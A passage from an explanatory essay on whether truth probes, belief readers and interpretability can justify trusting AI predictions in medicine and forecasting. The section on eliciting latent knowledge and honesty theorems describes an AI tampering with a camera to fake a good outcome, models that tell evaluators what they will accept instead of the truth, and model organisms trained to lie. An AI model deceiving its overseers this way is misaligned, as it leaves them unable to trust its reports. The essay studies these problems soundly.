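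Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to judge a model's answers on seven datasets, which included general knowledge, biology and arithmetic questions. Probes trained on one general knowledge dataset worked on others, but most other pairings did much worse. Transfer was especially poor for the biology and mathematics questions.

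To explain this, Azizian and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the directions that the probes had learned. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, which are at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, while the two most similar general knowledge datasets were above 0.7. More similar directions generally transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. The researchers treat the geometry as the cause of the failures, but similarity explained only about a third of the variation, and a correlation can't establish the cause. "Orthogonal" is also a strong word for these results. In a space with 3,584 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.3 or 0.4 would still be a substantial overlap.

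Their other experiments are more worrying for anyone hoping to use probes on new questions. Training a probe on six datasets didn't make it reliable on the seventh. Even the best weighted combination of the six separate directions fell short, although the researchers used answers from the seventh dataset to choose the weights. A probe trained on all seven came close to matching the specialised probes. So varied training questions seem to help mainly when they include the kind of question the user cares about, which is impossible if those questions are unresolved.

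The two studies disagree partly because they use different standards. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 on a new task passes Bao and colleagues' test for negation, but Azizian and colleagues would count it as a failure if a probe trained on that task reached 0.85. The training tasks also differ. Statements written by someone else test whether a model recognises a fact, while the model's own answers may also reveal how difficult the question was for it. Neither difference fully explains why training on simple statements worked so well for exam questions in one study, while switching datasets reduced performance so much in the other.

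Several kinds of question do seem to share a signal, but it is hard to know in advance where it will work. How unfamiliar a question looks isn't a reliable guide. Mishra and colleagues found that the Reddit questions looked less like the training questions than MedMCQA's did, yet the larger models' probes did better on the Reddit questions. Comparing probe directions doesn't help either, because the user would need answers to the new questions to train a second probe.

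### Drugs that don't exist

Most probes have to classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, using statements they wrote about cities, word meanings and the uses of drugs, including some about invented things. One example is the false statement that the sleeping pill zolpidem treats angina. Another is the statement that "Alostat" treats "candigemia", neither of which exists.

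Researchers gave three standard probes a way to abstain when the score didn't clearly favour one label. Across 16 models, the probes still often labelled statements about invented things true or false with high confidence. They also did worse when trained on one subject and tested on another. Asking the model directly worked better in some settings, although the models tended to overuse one of the labels when they answered this way.

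Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that learns three labels (true, false and neither) and examines every word in a statement instead of only the last. It transferred better between statements about cities, words and drugs than the standard probes did. It also did better than a simpler three-way probe, so the extra label doesn't explain the whole improvement. The directions it found for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, so a low score for truth may mean the model lacks information about the statement rather than represents it as false.

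An option to answer "neither" would be useful for new medical claims. But the invented statements contain names that no model has seen, and a probe could learn to recognise strange names. An untested claim that a familiar diabetes drug slows Alzheimer's disease contains no such names. The researchers suggest a more natural test that uses real facts from after a model's training.

### Vague questions and unsupported summaries

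Some medical probes look for things that people can check without waiting for an outcome. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise vague medical questions, such as whether someone can take ibuprofen for pain, with no mention of their age or other conditions. To create vague examples, they had a language model remove details from clear exam questions or make them less precise.

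The probe separated clear questions from vague ones almost perfectly on the exam sets used in training, and its AUROC stayed above 0.85 on new ones. When trained on MedQA and tested on MedMCQA, it had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.997, depending on the model. Correctness probes failed on this same pair of datasets, so some signals can carry over between them even when others don't. The probe's probabilities transferred less well, with an average ECE of 0.08 on MedQA and 0.23 on a set not used in training.

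These AUROCs may be too high, because the clear questions kept their original wording while a language model wrote the vague ones. The probe may partly have learned to distinguish original from model-written text. Liu and colleagues also report that replacing the questions the probe flagged with their clear originals raised models' accuracy by an average of 9.48 percentage points. But this test included only vague questions, so a system that asked for clarification every time would have done about as well.

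Another probe checks whether statements in a patient's discharge summary are supported by the hospital's records. In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) ran each summary through a model twice, with and without the record of the patient's stay. Including the record should make a drug's name in the summary much easier to predict if the record says the patient takes that drug, but should make little difference if the record never mentions it. A classifier combined hundreds of measurements like this for each word or word fragment.

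The researchers tested the method on 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by a language model, in which medical experts had marked the unsupported passages. They measured performance with AUPRC, which averages the share of flagged text that is unsupported as the classifier flags more text. Unsupported passages made up about 7% of the text in the doctors' summaries, so flagging at random would score about 0.07. With Mistral 7B, the method scored 0.60 on these summaries, compared with 0.09 for the best rival method. On the language model's summaries, where errors were rarer, the scores were 0.31 and 0.21.

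The comparison favours their method because it was trained on the experts' labels and most of the other methods weren't. The method's most consistently useful measurement came from the scores the model gives to possible next words, so a user might get much of the benefit without examining the model's inner layers. All the patient records came from one hospital, and Xiao and colleagues haven't tested the method on other documents, such as radiology reports.

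Both probes could make medical AI safer, and neither requires waiting for outcomes. To use them on a new kind of text, hospital staff can label a few hundred examples and check the results within days. But a clear question can still get a wrong answer, and a faithful summary can repeat a mistaken diagnosis from the record.

### Claims with no answer key

Exam boards include only questions whose answers doctors already agree on, so a probe may succeed partly by detecting that the model has seen a claim before. That wouldn't help with a new claim, such as that a recently developed drug lowers deaths from heart failure. Bao and colleagues warn that their probes probably capture a mixture of truth and widely accepted belief. The two nearly always match on exam questions, so you can't tell from a high score which one a probe detects.

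None of the studies described here tested probes on treatment claims that trials settled only after the model was trained. Researchers could run this test on existing models by collecting trials that reported results after a model's training cutoff, turning each trial's hypothesis into a claim, and using the result as the label. They could train the probe on earlier trials and compare it with P(True) and the success rate of similar treatments.

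If half the claims turned out to be true and the probe's real AUROC was 0.65, such a test would need only about 120 claims to have an 80% chance of showing that the probe was better than guessing. If the AUROC was only 0.56, as on MedMCQA, the test would need about 730. In practice, it would need more in either case, because trial results are noisy too.

The errors that Mishra and colleagues found suggest that the hardest claims for a probe to judge would be false ones with a reasonable explanation. One question described a 62-year-old with worsening pain in the finger joints. The probe gave a score of 1.000 to a wrong answer, that the cause was an immune attack on the cartilage. That would be a reasonable explanation for rheumatoid arthritis, but this patient had osteoarthritis. Most treatments that reach a large trial also have a reasonable explanation, including the ones that turn out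 not to work.

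## If we could read a model's beliefs, would they be true?

Suppose researchers solved every problem with probes and built a perfect belief reader, which could show the answer that any model believes is most likely for any question. A user could ask whether a new drug lowers deaths from heart failure and see the model's belief, even if its written answer differed. The user would still have to judge whether that belief is true.

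### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches the answerer's own best guess. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give both ideas a mathematical form. Let Y be the fact in question and x everything the model has observed. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if, for every other possible answer ŷ:

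P(Y = y given x) ≥ P(Y = ŷ given x)

These are the model's own probabilities, so an honest answer can be false. A language model trained on all the medical literature available in 1980 would probably have said that stress and excess acid cause most stomach ulcers, because doctors generally blamed them at the time. That answer would have been honest, and a perfect belief reader would have shown the same thing, but researchers later showed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes a large share of ulcers.

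Friedl and colleagues use football referees to illustrate two ways this can happen. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their rare mistakes. Nobody in his position could have done better. Another has perfect linesmen but thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. The 1980 model would be like the first referee if the literature contained no sign of the bacterium, and like the second if it contained enough clues but the model failed to put them together. A more capable model would avoid only the second kind of mistake.

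This definition of honesty doesn't suit forecasts well. A model that gives the trade agreement a 51% chance and one that gives it 99% would both be honest if they answered "yes". Friedl and colleagues chose a single best guess because language models mostly make plain assertions, and they acknowledge that other readings of a question would need other definitions. Someone using forecasts would want the belief reader to show the probability, and would still need many outcomes to check its calibration.

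### The diamond in the vault

A model might also have information that its outputs don't reveal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imagined AI that controls a building designed to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the security camera would show if the AI carried out a plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video could look just as good if the plan involved swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. Since the predictor forecasts the video correctly, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering.

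The developers could add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train it on situations simple enough for people to understand, since they can only supply reliable answers for those, and hope that it also answered correctly when people couldn't follow what was happening.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and answers "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. When people can tell what is happening, the two reporters give the same answers, so the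 training data doesn't favour either. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the data favours the human simulator, which reproduces them.

Better training data helps only up to a point. A person could secretly plan some tampering and then supply the right answers, which would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people to recognise more tricks, but the predictor might still rely on something these people didn't understand. In the worst case, known as ontology mismatch, nothing in the predictor's internal representation corresponds to a diamond. Similarly, a medical model might predict survival from thousands of numerical patterns, none of which means "this drug works".

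In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, but researchers are still working on the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal one. This is a sensible idea, but no ideal evaluator is available during training, so developers would again have to hope that the model extrapolates correctly.

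### When honest answers are also true

Friedl and colleagues study the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Developers can check its answers about these measurements. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers can't directly reward correct answers about it. But sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer it, and the developers want to hear its best guess.

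In the paper, a model is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward however conditions change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows zero, and the model has this information. If its reward depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable model will stop repeating the zero and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which a model's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The argument goes as follows:

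1. Let δ be a limit on how much expected reward the model loses, under any conditions, compared with the best possible answers. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt implies that the errors in the model's probabilities are then at most about Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment.
2. Suppose the model's observations settle the question, so that the correct probability of the true answer is 1. The model must then give the true answer a probability of at least 1 − Cδ.
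3. If Cδ is less than one half, the true answer gets more than half of the probability. It is therefore the model's best guess, and an honest model will state it.

If C were 10, for instance, the model would have to lose less than 0.05 of the reward.

The theorem covers almost all environments that meet certain conditions. The best answer must depend on the state of the world, and the model's answer must not change the facts that determine its reward. A published forecast that a bank will fail could break the second condition by causing a run on the bank. The model and its developers must also divide the world into the same variables, so the theorem doesn't cover ontology mismatch. Finally, the model must not be mistaken about what it observes.

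The most important requirement here is that observations settle the question. Friedl and colleagues first require only that the most likely answer is almost always right, which sounds weaker, but they prove that the two requirements are equivalent. A weather report might settle whether the sun was shining, but the documents available in 2027 don't settle whether two countries will sign an agreement in 2030, and medical records may not settle whether a drug works.

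The theorem therefore doesn't cover the predictions for which users most need a substitute for outcomes. Even a perfectly honest and capable model will sometimes get these predictions wrong. Rewarding true answers can still encourage honesty, because a model rewarded for matching the eventual outcome does best by stating its best guess. But developers can't give that reward until they know the outcome.

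### Two goals with the same training record

An evaluator usually decides which answers earn a reward. Friedl and colleagues call a model an evaluation simulator if it gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept. This broadens the idea of a human simulator to include machine evaluators.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every robustly capable model will be an evaluation simulator (Theorem 5.1). Suppose a model was asked in 1980 what causes ulcers, and graders always marked "bacteria" wrong. A model that had worked out the real cause would score higher by answering "stress". Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because if a grader mismarks one answer in 20 at random, the right answer still scores highest on average.

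Developers might try to avoid this by training only on questions that the evaluator is certain to get right. Theorem 5.2 shows that this isn't enough to guarantee honesty:

1. A model could have the goal of giving the most probable answer or the goal of giving the answer that the evaluator will accept.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, so the same answers are best for both goals. A model with either goal can earn the full reward.
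3. The evaluator does make mistakes under some conditions outside training. There, the two goals call for different answers.
4. A skilled model that always seeks the evaluator's approval would therefore perform perfectly in training and then give the evaluator's wrong answers elsewhere.
5. If the training procedure is indifferent between models that perform perfectly in training, it may produce this one.

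The theorem assumes indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce either model. It follows almost immediately from this assumption that developers can't be certain of getting an honest one. The theorem doesn't give a probability for the bad result, so the risk could be 99% or one in a million.

Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, tends to find some solutions more often than others that fit the data equally well. It might favour direct translation, since the model already represents what is happening and would otherwise have to simulate the evaluator too. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, but said it wasn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. They also examined ways to push training towards the direct translator and concluded that none was sufficient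 in the worst case. Perfect training scores don't show that a training method favours honest models, so developers who want to rely on a model's honesty need other evidence that their method does.

### What a track record can't rule out

An honest model and an evaluation simulator with the same abilities give the same answers to every question the evaluator gets right, so each of those answers has a likelihood ratio of 1. If a user starts with even odds between the two models and then sees 10,000 such answers, the odds will still be even.

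This problem is likely to be worst where outcomes are scarcest, because evaluators tend to be less reliable there. When developers train a forecaster on resolved questions, the evaluator checks the news after the event. It will rarely be wrong about whether two countries signed an agreement, so predicting its verdict is almost the same as predicting the event. For claims about drugs, the evaluator is more likely to be a panel of experts or a set of published studies, and these can support a false conclusion for decades. Developers who don't want to wait for outcomes might also ask experts to rate five-year forecasts for plausibility. A model could then learn to make forecasts that experts find plausible, even if they are inaccurate.

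This is a good reason to look inside models. An honest model and an evaluation simulator would answer some questions differently, so their internal computations must differ. Inspecting them might reveal the difference before one of those questions comes up. The impossibility result applies only to training that depends on behaviour alone, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods could provide another source of feedback.

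But the theorem provides no evidence that looking inside works. A probe usually learns from labels that people supply, so nearly the same argument applies to it. As with the exam questions, a high score can't show whether the probe detects what is true or what experts accept. Only questions that experts get wrong would distinguish the two, and nobody can knowingly include those in the training set with the right labels.

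Even a perfect belief reader would help only if the model's beliefs were more accurate than its statements. Suppose a model claims that 100 drugs work. It believes this about 80 of them and claims it about the other 20 only because its evaluator would agree. If 60% of the drugs it believes in work and 40% of the others do, then 56 of the 100 work. A user with a perfect belief reader could discard the 20 and raise the share that work from 56% to 60%. To do much better, the user would need a model with more accurate beliefs. Sarfati and colleagues' results on news forecasts suggest that the accuracy of a model's beliefs is often the main limit, since most of the errors they examined seemed to come from a lack of knowledge.

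### Do models have beliefs?

Some critics doubt that language models have beliefs to read. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because it is useful. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

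These replies show only that models could have beliefs. The same philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), tested two probing methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and argued that neither was likely to succeed at finding beliefs even if models do have them. One of the methods, Azaria and Mitchell's, had done much worse on negated statements. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann's online summary, describes whether models have beliefs as largely an empirical question.

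Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a way to avoid part of the dispute. We can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70 without deciding whether it has a mind. Researchers can look for belief-like states in this weaker sense. That is probably enough for someone who only wants to know which outcome a model treats as likely.

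Chalmers points out that finding the right concepts inside a model doesn't show what the model believes about them. Activity related to "drug" and "survival" could mean that the model believes the drug improves survival, believes that it doesn't, or is only supposing that it does. He proposes a long-term project called thought logging, which would record a system's beliefs, probabilities and goals as they change. For example, a log might record that a chess program gives a move an 80% chance of winning. Current probes are far from this, because researchers have to choose each proposition in advance and need examples where they know whether it is true.

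A model may also have no settled belief about a question. Chalmers thinks that a model has a false belief if it keeps giving the same wrong answer, but may have no stable belief if its answer depends on the wording. This is a serious problem for forecasts. A model may store the capital of France in its weights, but it probably estimates the chance of a trade agreement only when someone asks. If it estimates 60% with one wording and 75% with another, even a perfect tool for reading beliefs would give the user two numbers to choose between.

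Many philosophers also think that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. Suppose a hospital reuses an old drug's code for a new drug. The model's activations might be the same as before, even though the code now refers to a different drug. Chalmers replies that researchers can include facts about the environment when they interpret a model, or limit themselves to content that depends only on the model's internal state. A user who wants to know about the new drug needs the facts about the environment.

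### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a representation inside a model counts as a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | Can researchers check it on unresolved questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model ought to know the answer | No |
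| Coherence | The readings are logically consistent and don't change with the wording | Yes |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading beliefs works across subjects | Only indirectly, using subjects with known answers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its answers | Partly, by changing it and observing the effect |

Accuracy is the hardest requirement to apply to unresolved questions. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins" and predictions about the economy in 2050, because a test needs settled answers. They considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, but decided this would be much harder to test. The 1980 model's belief about ulcers was reasonable but false. If a question is unresolved, we may only be able to confirm that a model's belief about it is reasonable.

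Researchers can test coherence without known answers, as they do when they check forecasts for consistency. Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence too weak by itself, because a representation of what most people in the West believe may be roughly coherent too. Uniformity would let researchers apply a method that works on settled questions to open ones, but the evidence on whether probes transfer is mixed.

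To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can alter it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and asking the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was probably using the belief. The test is harder when researchers don't know the model's goal, because accurate beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

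Together, the criteria would rule out many false leads, but an evaluation simulator could still meet them all. Its representation of what experts accept might be accurate, coherent and uniform, and it might use that representation to produce every answer. Researchers could distinguish that representation from one of the truth only with questions on which the experts are wrong and the model represents the right answer. They could usually identify such questions only after the experts had changed their minds.

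### Testing a belief reader

Researchers can test a belief reader only on models whose beliefs they already know. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to meet this requirement with 13 "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. These models learned to lie, and Cooney used their written reasoning to verify that they believed something different from what they said. An online summary with the same title reports that most existing model organisms don't meet this standard.

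Cooney compared four lie detectors. Two were probes, one used the probabilities that models assign to words, and one was a judge that read the model's written reasoning. In tests on 31 models of widely varying size, all four did better on more capable models when prompts induced the lying. On the model organisms, the probes and the word-probability method did much worse. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (chance is 0.5), but this was partly because the models' written reasoning had also been used to verify their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

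Some tests infer a model's beliefs from what it says at other times. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset that counts a wrong answer as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and it answers correctly without that instruction. This works for a question about the capital of France but not for one about a trade agreement in 2031, because nobody yet knows the answer to the second.

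## Does knowing how a model reached a prediction justify trusting it?

Probes and belief readers show which answer a model treats as likely, but not how the model arrived at it. Suppose two models predict a poor wheat harvest, one from rainfall records and the other from how often local newspapers mention drought. As long as the newspapers cover droughts reliably, the two models may have equally good track records. If the newspapers close their farming desks, only the newspaper model will start to fail. Someone who knew how both models worked could predict that failure without waiting for a bad harvest.

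### Why the route to a prediction might matter

The argument for examining mechanisms has three steps:

1. Every successful model relies on some relationship between its input and the outcome.
2. Some relationships, like the one between rain and crops, hold under a wide range of conditions. Others hold only because of circumstances that can easily change.
3. A model that relies on a lasting relationship should therefore keep working in new conditions, so its past results are better evidence about its future ones.

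If this is right, a user with 100 resolved one-year forecasts from a model would have more reason to trust its five-year forecasts after learning that both sets rely on the same lasting relationship.

People often trust a model more if it predicts from causes, which is a useful guide but not a strict rule. Rain makes crops grow and newspaper articles don't, so the rainfall model seems safer. But predicting from effects can also work well. Doctors diagnose diseases from symptoms, which are effects, and this is reliable because most diseases keep producing the same symptoms. A model can also rely on a real cause and still fail. If the region's farmers installed irrigation, the rainfall model would predict poor harvests in dry years even though the crops would grow well.

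A user therefore needs to know which relationships in the data the model relies on and whether they will last, but examining the model can only show which ones it relies on.

### Shortcuts in medical models

The best-known example comes from a large American project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. But a less accurate model, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

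The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the intensive care that lowered their death rate.

More test cases from the same hospitals wouldn't have revealed the problem, because each asthma patient who survived intensive care would have seemed to confirm the rule. Researchers could have found the error from outcomes alone only by sending asthma patients home and recording how many died. This is one of the strongest cases for examining mechanisms, because reading the rule replaced outcome data that nobody could ethically have collected.

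The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern because a simpler model had, but nobody found the pattern inside the network. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried about other patterns they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received more aggressive care, and the network might then have recommended sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see and change the weight on asthma.

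Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that was both readable and accurate, using one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each risk factor and a few terms for pairs of factors:

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can plot each term in the model and redraw any that look dangerous. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843 on the same data. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but said this would need investigation. So even when people can read the whole model, they may not know which parts of it to trust. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already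 knew that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about a new drug.

Some chest X-ray models have taken another shortcut, relying on markings that vary between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each supply 100 X-rays, and 30 patients at one hospital have pneumonia but only two at the other. A model that uses only the marking to assign a higher risk to everyone at the hospital with more cases would have an AUROC of 0.76. Its AUROC within either hospital would be 0.5, because it has no information about anyone's lungs.

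Testing within groups can therefore sometimes expose a shortcut without anyone looking inside the model. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to models that infer cancer mutations from microscope images of tumours. A University of Warwick press release, *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, gives the example of mutations in a gene called BRAF. These often occur in tumours that also have microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, so a model can predict the mutation fairly well by recognising signs of the instability.

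The researchers analysed samples from more than 8,000 patients with four types of cancer. Accuracy fell substantially when they tested the models within a single group of tumours, such as those with microsatellite instability. For some predictions, the models were right just over 80% of the time, but predictions based on tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess, were right about 75% of the time.

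Testing a model on patients from other hospitals may not reveal this kind of shortcut. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* (2023) reported "clinical-grade" prediction of BRAF mutations in a large external group of patients with colorectal cancer. Those models may not have used the shortcut, but this result can't rule it out, because the mutation and the instability tend to occur together in other hospitals' patients too.

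Group tests also require known outcomes within each group, and researchers have to think of the right groups to compare. Inspecting the model's internals could help them do this. If they found that a feature for microsatellite instability strongly influenced the BRAF prediction, they could order genetic tests for a small number of well-chosen tumours instead of a large random sample.

### Why a bad mechanism counts for more than a good one

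A test score shows how often a model is right in conditions like those of the test. If we also know what shortcut the model uses, we can tell in which other conditions it will fail. The model that reads hospital markings would be useless at a third hospital, even though its AUROC on the combined X-rays is 0.76. Collecting thousands more X-rays from the original two hospitals would make that score more precise but wouldn't improve the model's performance elsewhere.

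A plausible mechanism is much weaker evidence for trusting a model than a shortcut is for distrusting it. Researchers can show that a model relies on shortcuts by finding one, but to rule them out, they would have to account for everything that influences its predictions.

Models can also reach the same answer by several routes at once. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer. But they also found a shortcut that doesn't depend on working out the state. Someone who had found only the route through Texas could easily have mistaken it for the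 whole explanation.

In the earlier forecasting example, 136 outcomes raised a user's confidence in a model from 50% to 95%. The same example shows how much finding a shortcut and finding a plausible mechanism can differ in strength as evidence. Suppose an inspection finds a serious shortcut in 30% of unsound models and mistakenly reports one in 2% of sound models. Suppose other inspections look for a plausible mechanism and find one in 90% of sound models and 60% of unsound ones.

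| Finding | Effect on the odds that the model is sound | Equivalent number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | Divided by 15 | 125 against the model |
| No shortcut | Multiplied by 1.4 | 16 in its favour |
| A plausible mechanism | Multiplied by 1.5 | 19 in its favour |

The percentages are invented, but the imbalance will be similar whenever inspections miss most shortcuts, and it would shrink with better tools. If inspections found a shortcut in 95% of unsound models, a clean result would provide as much evidence as about 138 outcomes, enough to replace the whole track record in this example. So the case for trusting a model because of its mechanism depends largely on how thorough the inspection is.

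A model that relies on a shortcut can still be useful. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the original pneumonia model as good for health insurers, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they currently receive, and asthma patients do have a lower risk under that care. Before rejecting a model because of its mechanism, a user should ask whether the relationship it relies on will still hold in the intended use.

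### Tracing a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled several medical cases. They first built a replacement model that uses 30 million features, many of which people can interpret, to approximate the original model's neurons. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the model's answer, removed the minor connections and grouped related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by changing features in the original.

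In the main case, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model was asked which one other symptom to check for. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are important signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy.

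Features for pre-eclampsia were active inside the model, although the word didn't appear in the prompt. Features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by those for high blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia features in turn activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two in the model's most likely answers. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can cause similar pain, were also active.

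The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features. The features for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia became inactive, and the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This is good evidence that the pre-eclampsia features helped produce the original answer. A probe alone could have shown only that the model's activations contained information about the condition.

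The experiment provides much less evidence about whether to trust the model with other patients. The case had textbook symptoms, and any obstetrician could have judged the answer without seeing the graph. The strong influence of pregnancy makes sense, but a model that relied on it too heavily might suggest pre-eclampsia for a pregnant woman who had gallstones. Researchers could test for this by tracing cases in which the obvious diagnosis was wrong.

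Another case was harder to interpret. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. As expected, features for heart failure received input from the features for his symptoms. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, also contributed to the answer but received only weak input from the symptom features. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses or was influenced by how dangerous one of them is. The question was sensible either way, but a user would want to know which explanation was right before relying on the model in less typical cases.

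Lindsey and colleagues report that the model seems to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more medically sound than others. Their graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are some of those successes. They warn that the medical results don't justify trusting a model's answers without a human expert. It is also hard to establish whether such graphs are accurate.

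Tracing may be more useful for identifying answers that a user shouldn't trust. Lindsey and colleagues found features that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to say it can't answer. These are active by default, but features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were active, although the model apparently lacked the information it needed. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer.

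A forecasting model could make a similar mistake about a country that is often in the news. It might have a lot of information about the country's politics but almost none about whether the country will sign a trade agreement. If tracing showed that the model's confidence came from familiarity with the country, the user would have a good reason to discount the forecast years before the outcome is known.

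### Predicting mistakes from a model's mechanism

To find out whether models with good mechanisms are right more often, researchers have to compare many right and wrong answers, because a few traced cases aren't enough. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They identified the steps a model uses when it answers familiar questions correctly, then tested whether using the same steps predicted correct answers to less familiar questions.

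They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks. One involves sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right completion is "Mary". Earlier work had found that models solve this partly by representing whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model has represented this position properly in a new sentence. It works roughly as follows:

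1. Take a sentence that the model is known to complete correctly, in which the answer is the second name.
2. Run the model on a new sentence in which the answer is the first name, and copy the part of its activations that represents the position.
3. Run the model on the known sentence again, but replace that part of its activations with the copy.
4. See whether the model now gives the first name in the known sentence instead of the second.

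The replacement in step 3 is:

mixed activations = (I − QᵀQ) × known activations + QᵀQ × new activations

Q picks out the directions that represent the position, so the formula takes those directions from the new sentence and everything else from the known one. Researchers train Q until such replacements change the model's answers in the expected way. To score a new sentence, they make the replacement in several known sentences and calculate the share that give the expected answer. The model's answer to the new sentence is more likely to be right if eight out of ten replacements give the expected answer, a score of 0.8, than if only three do.

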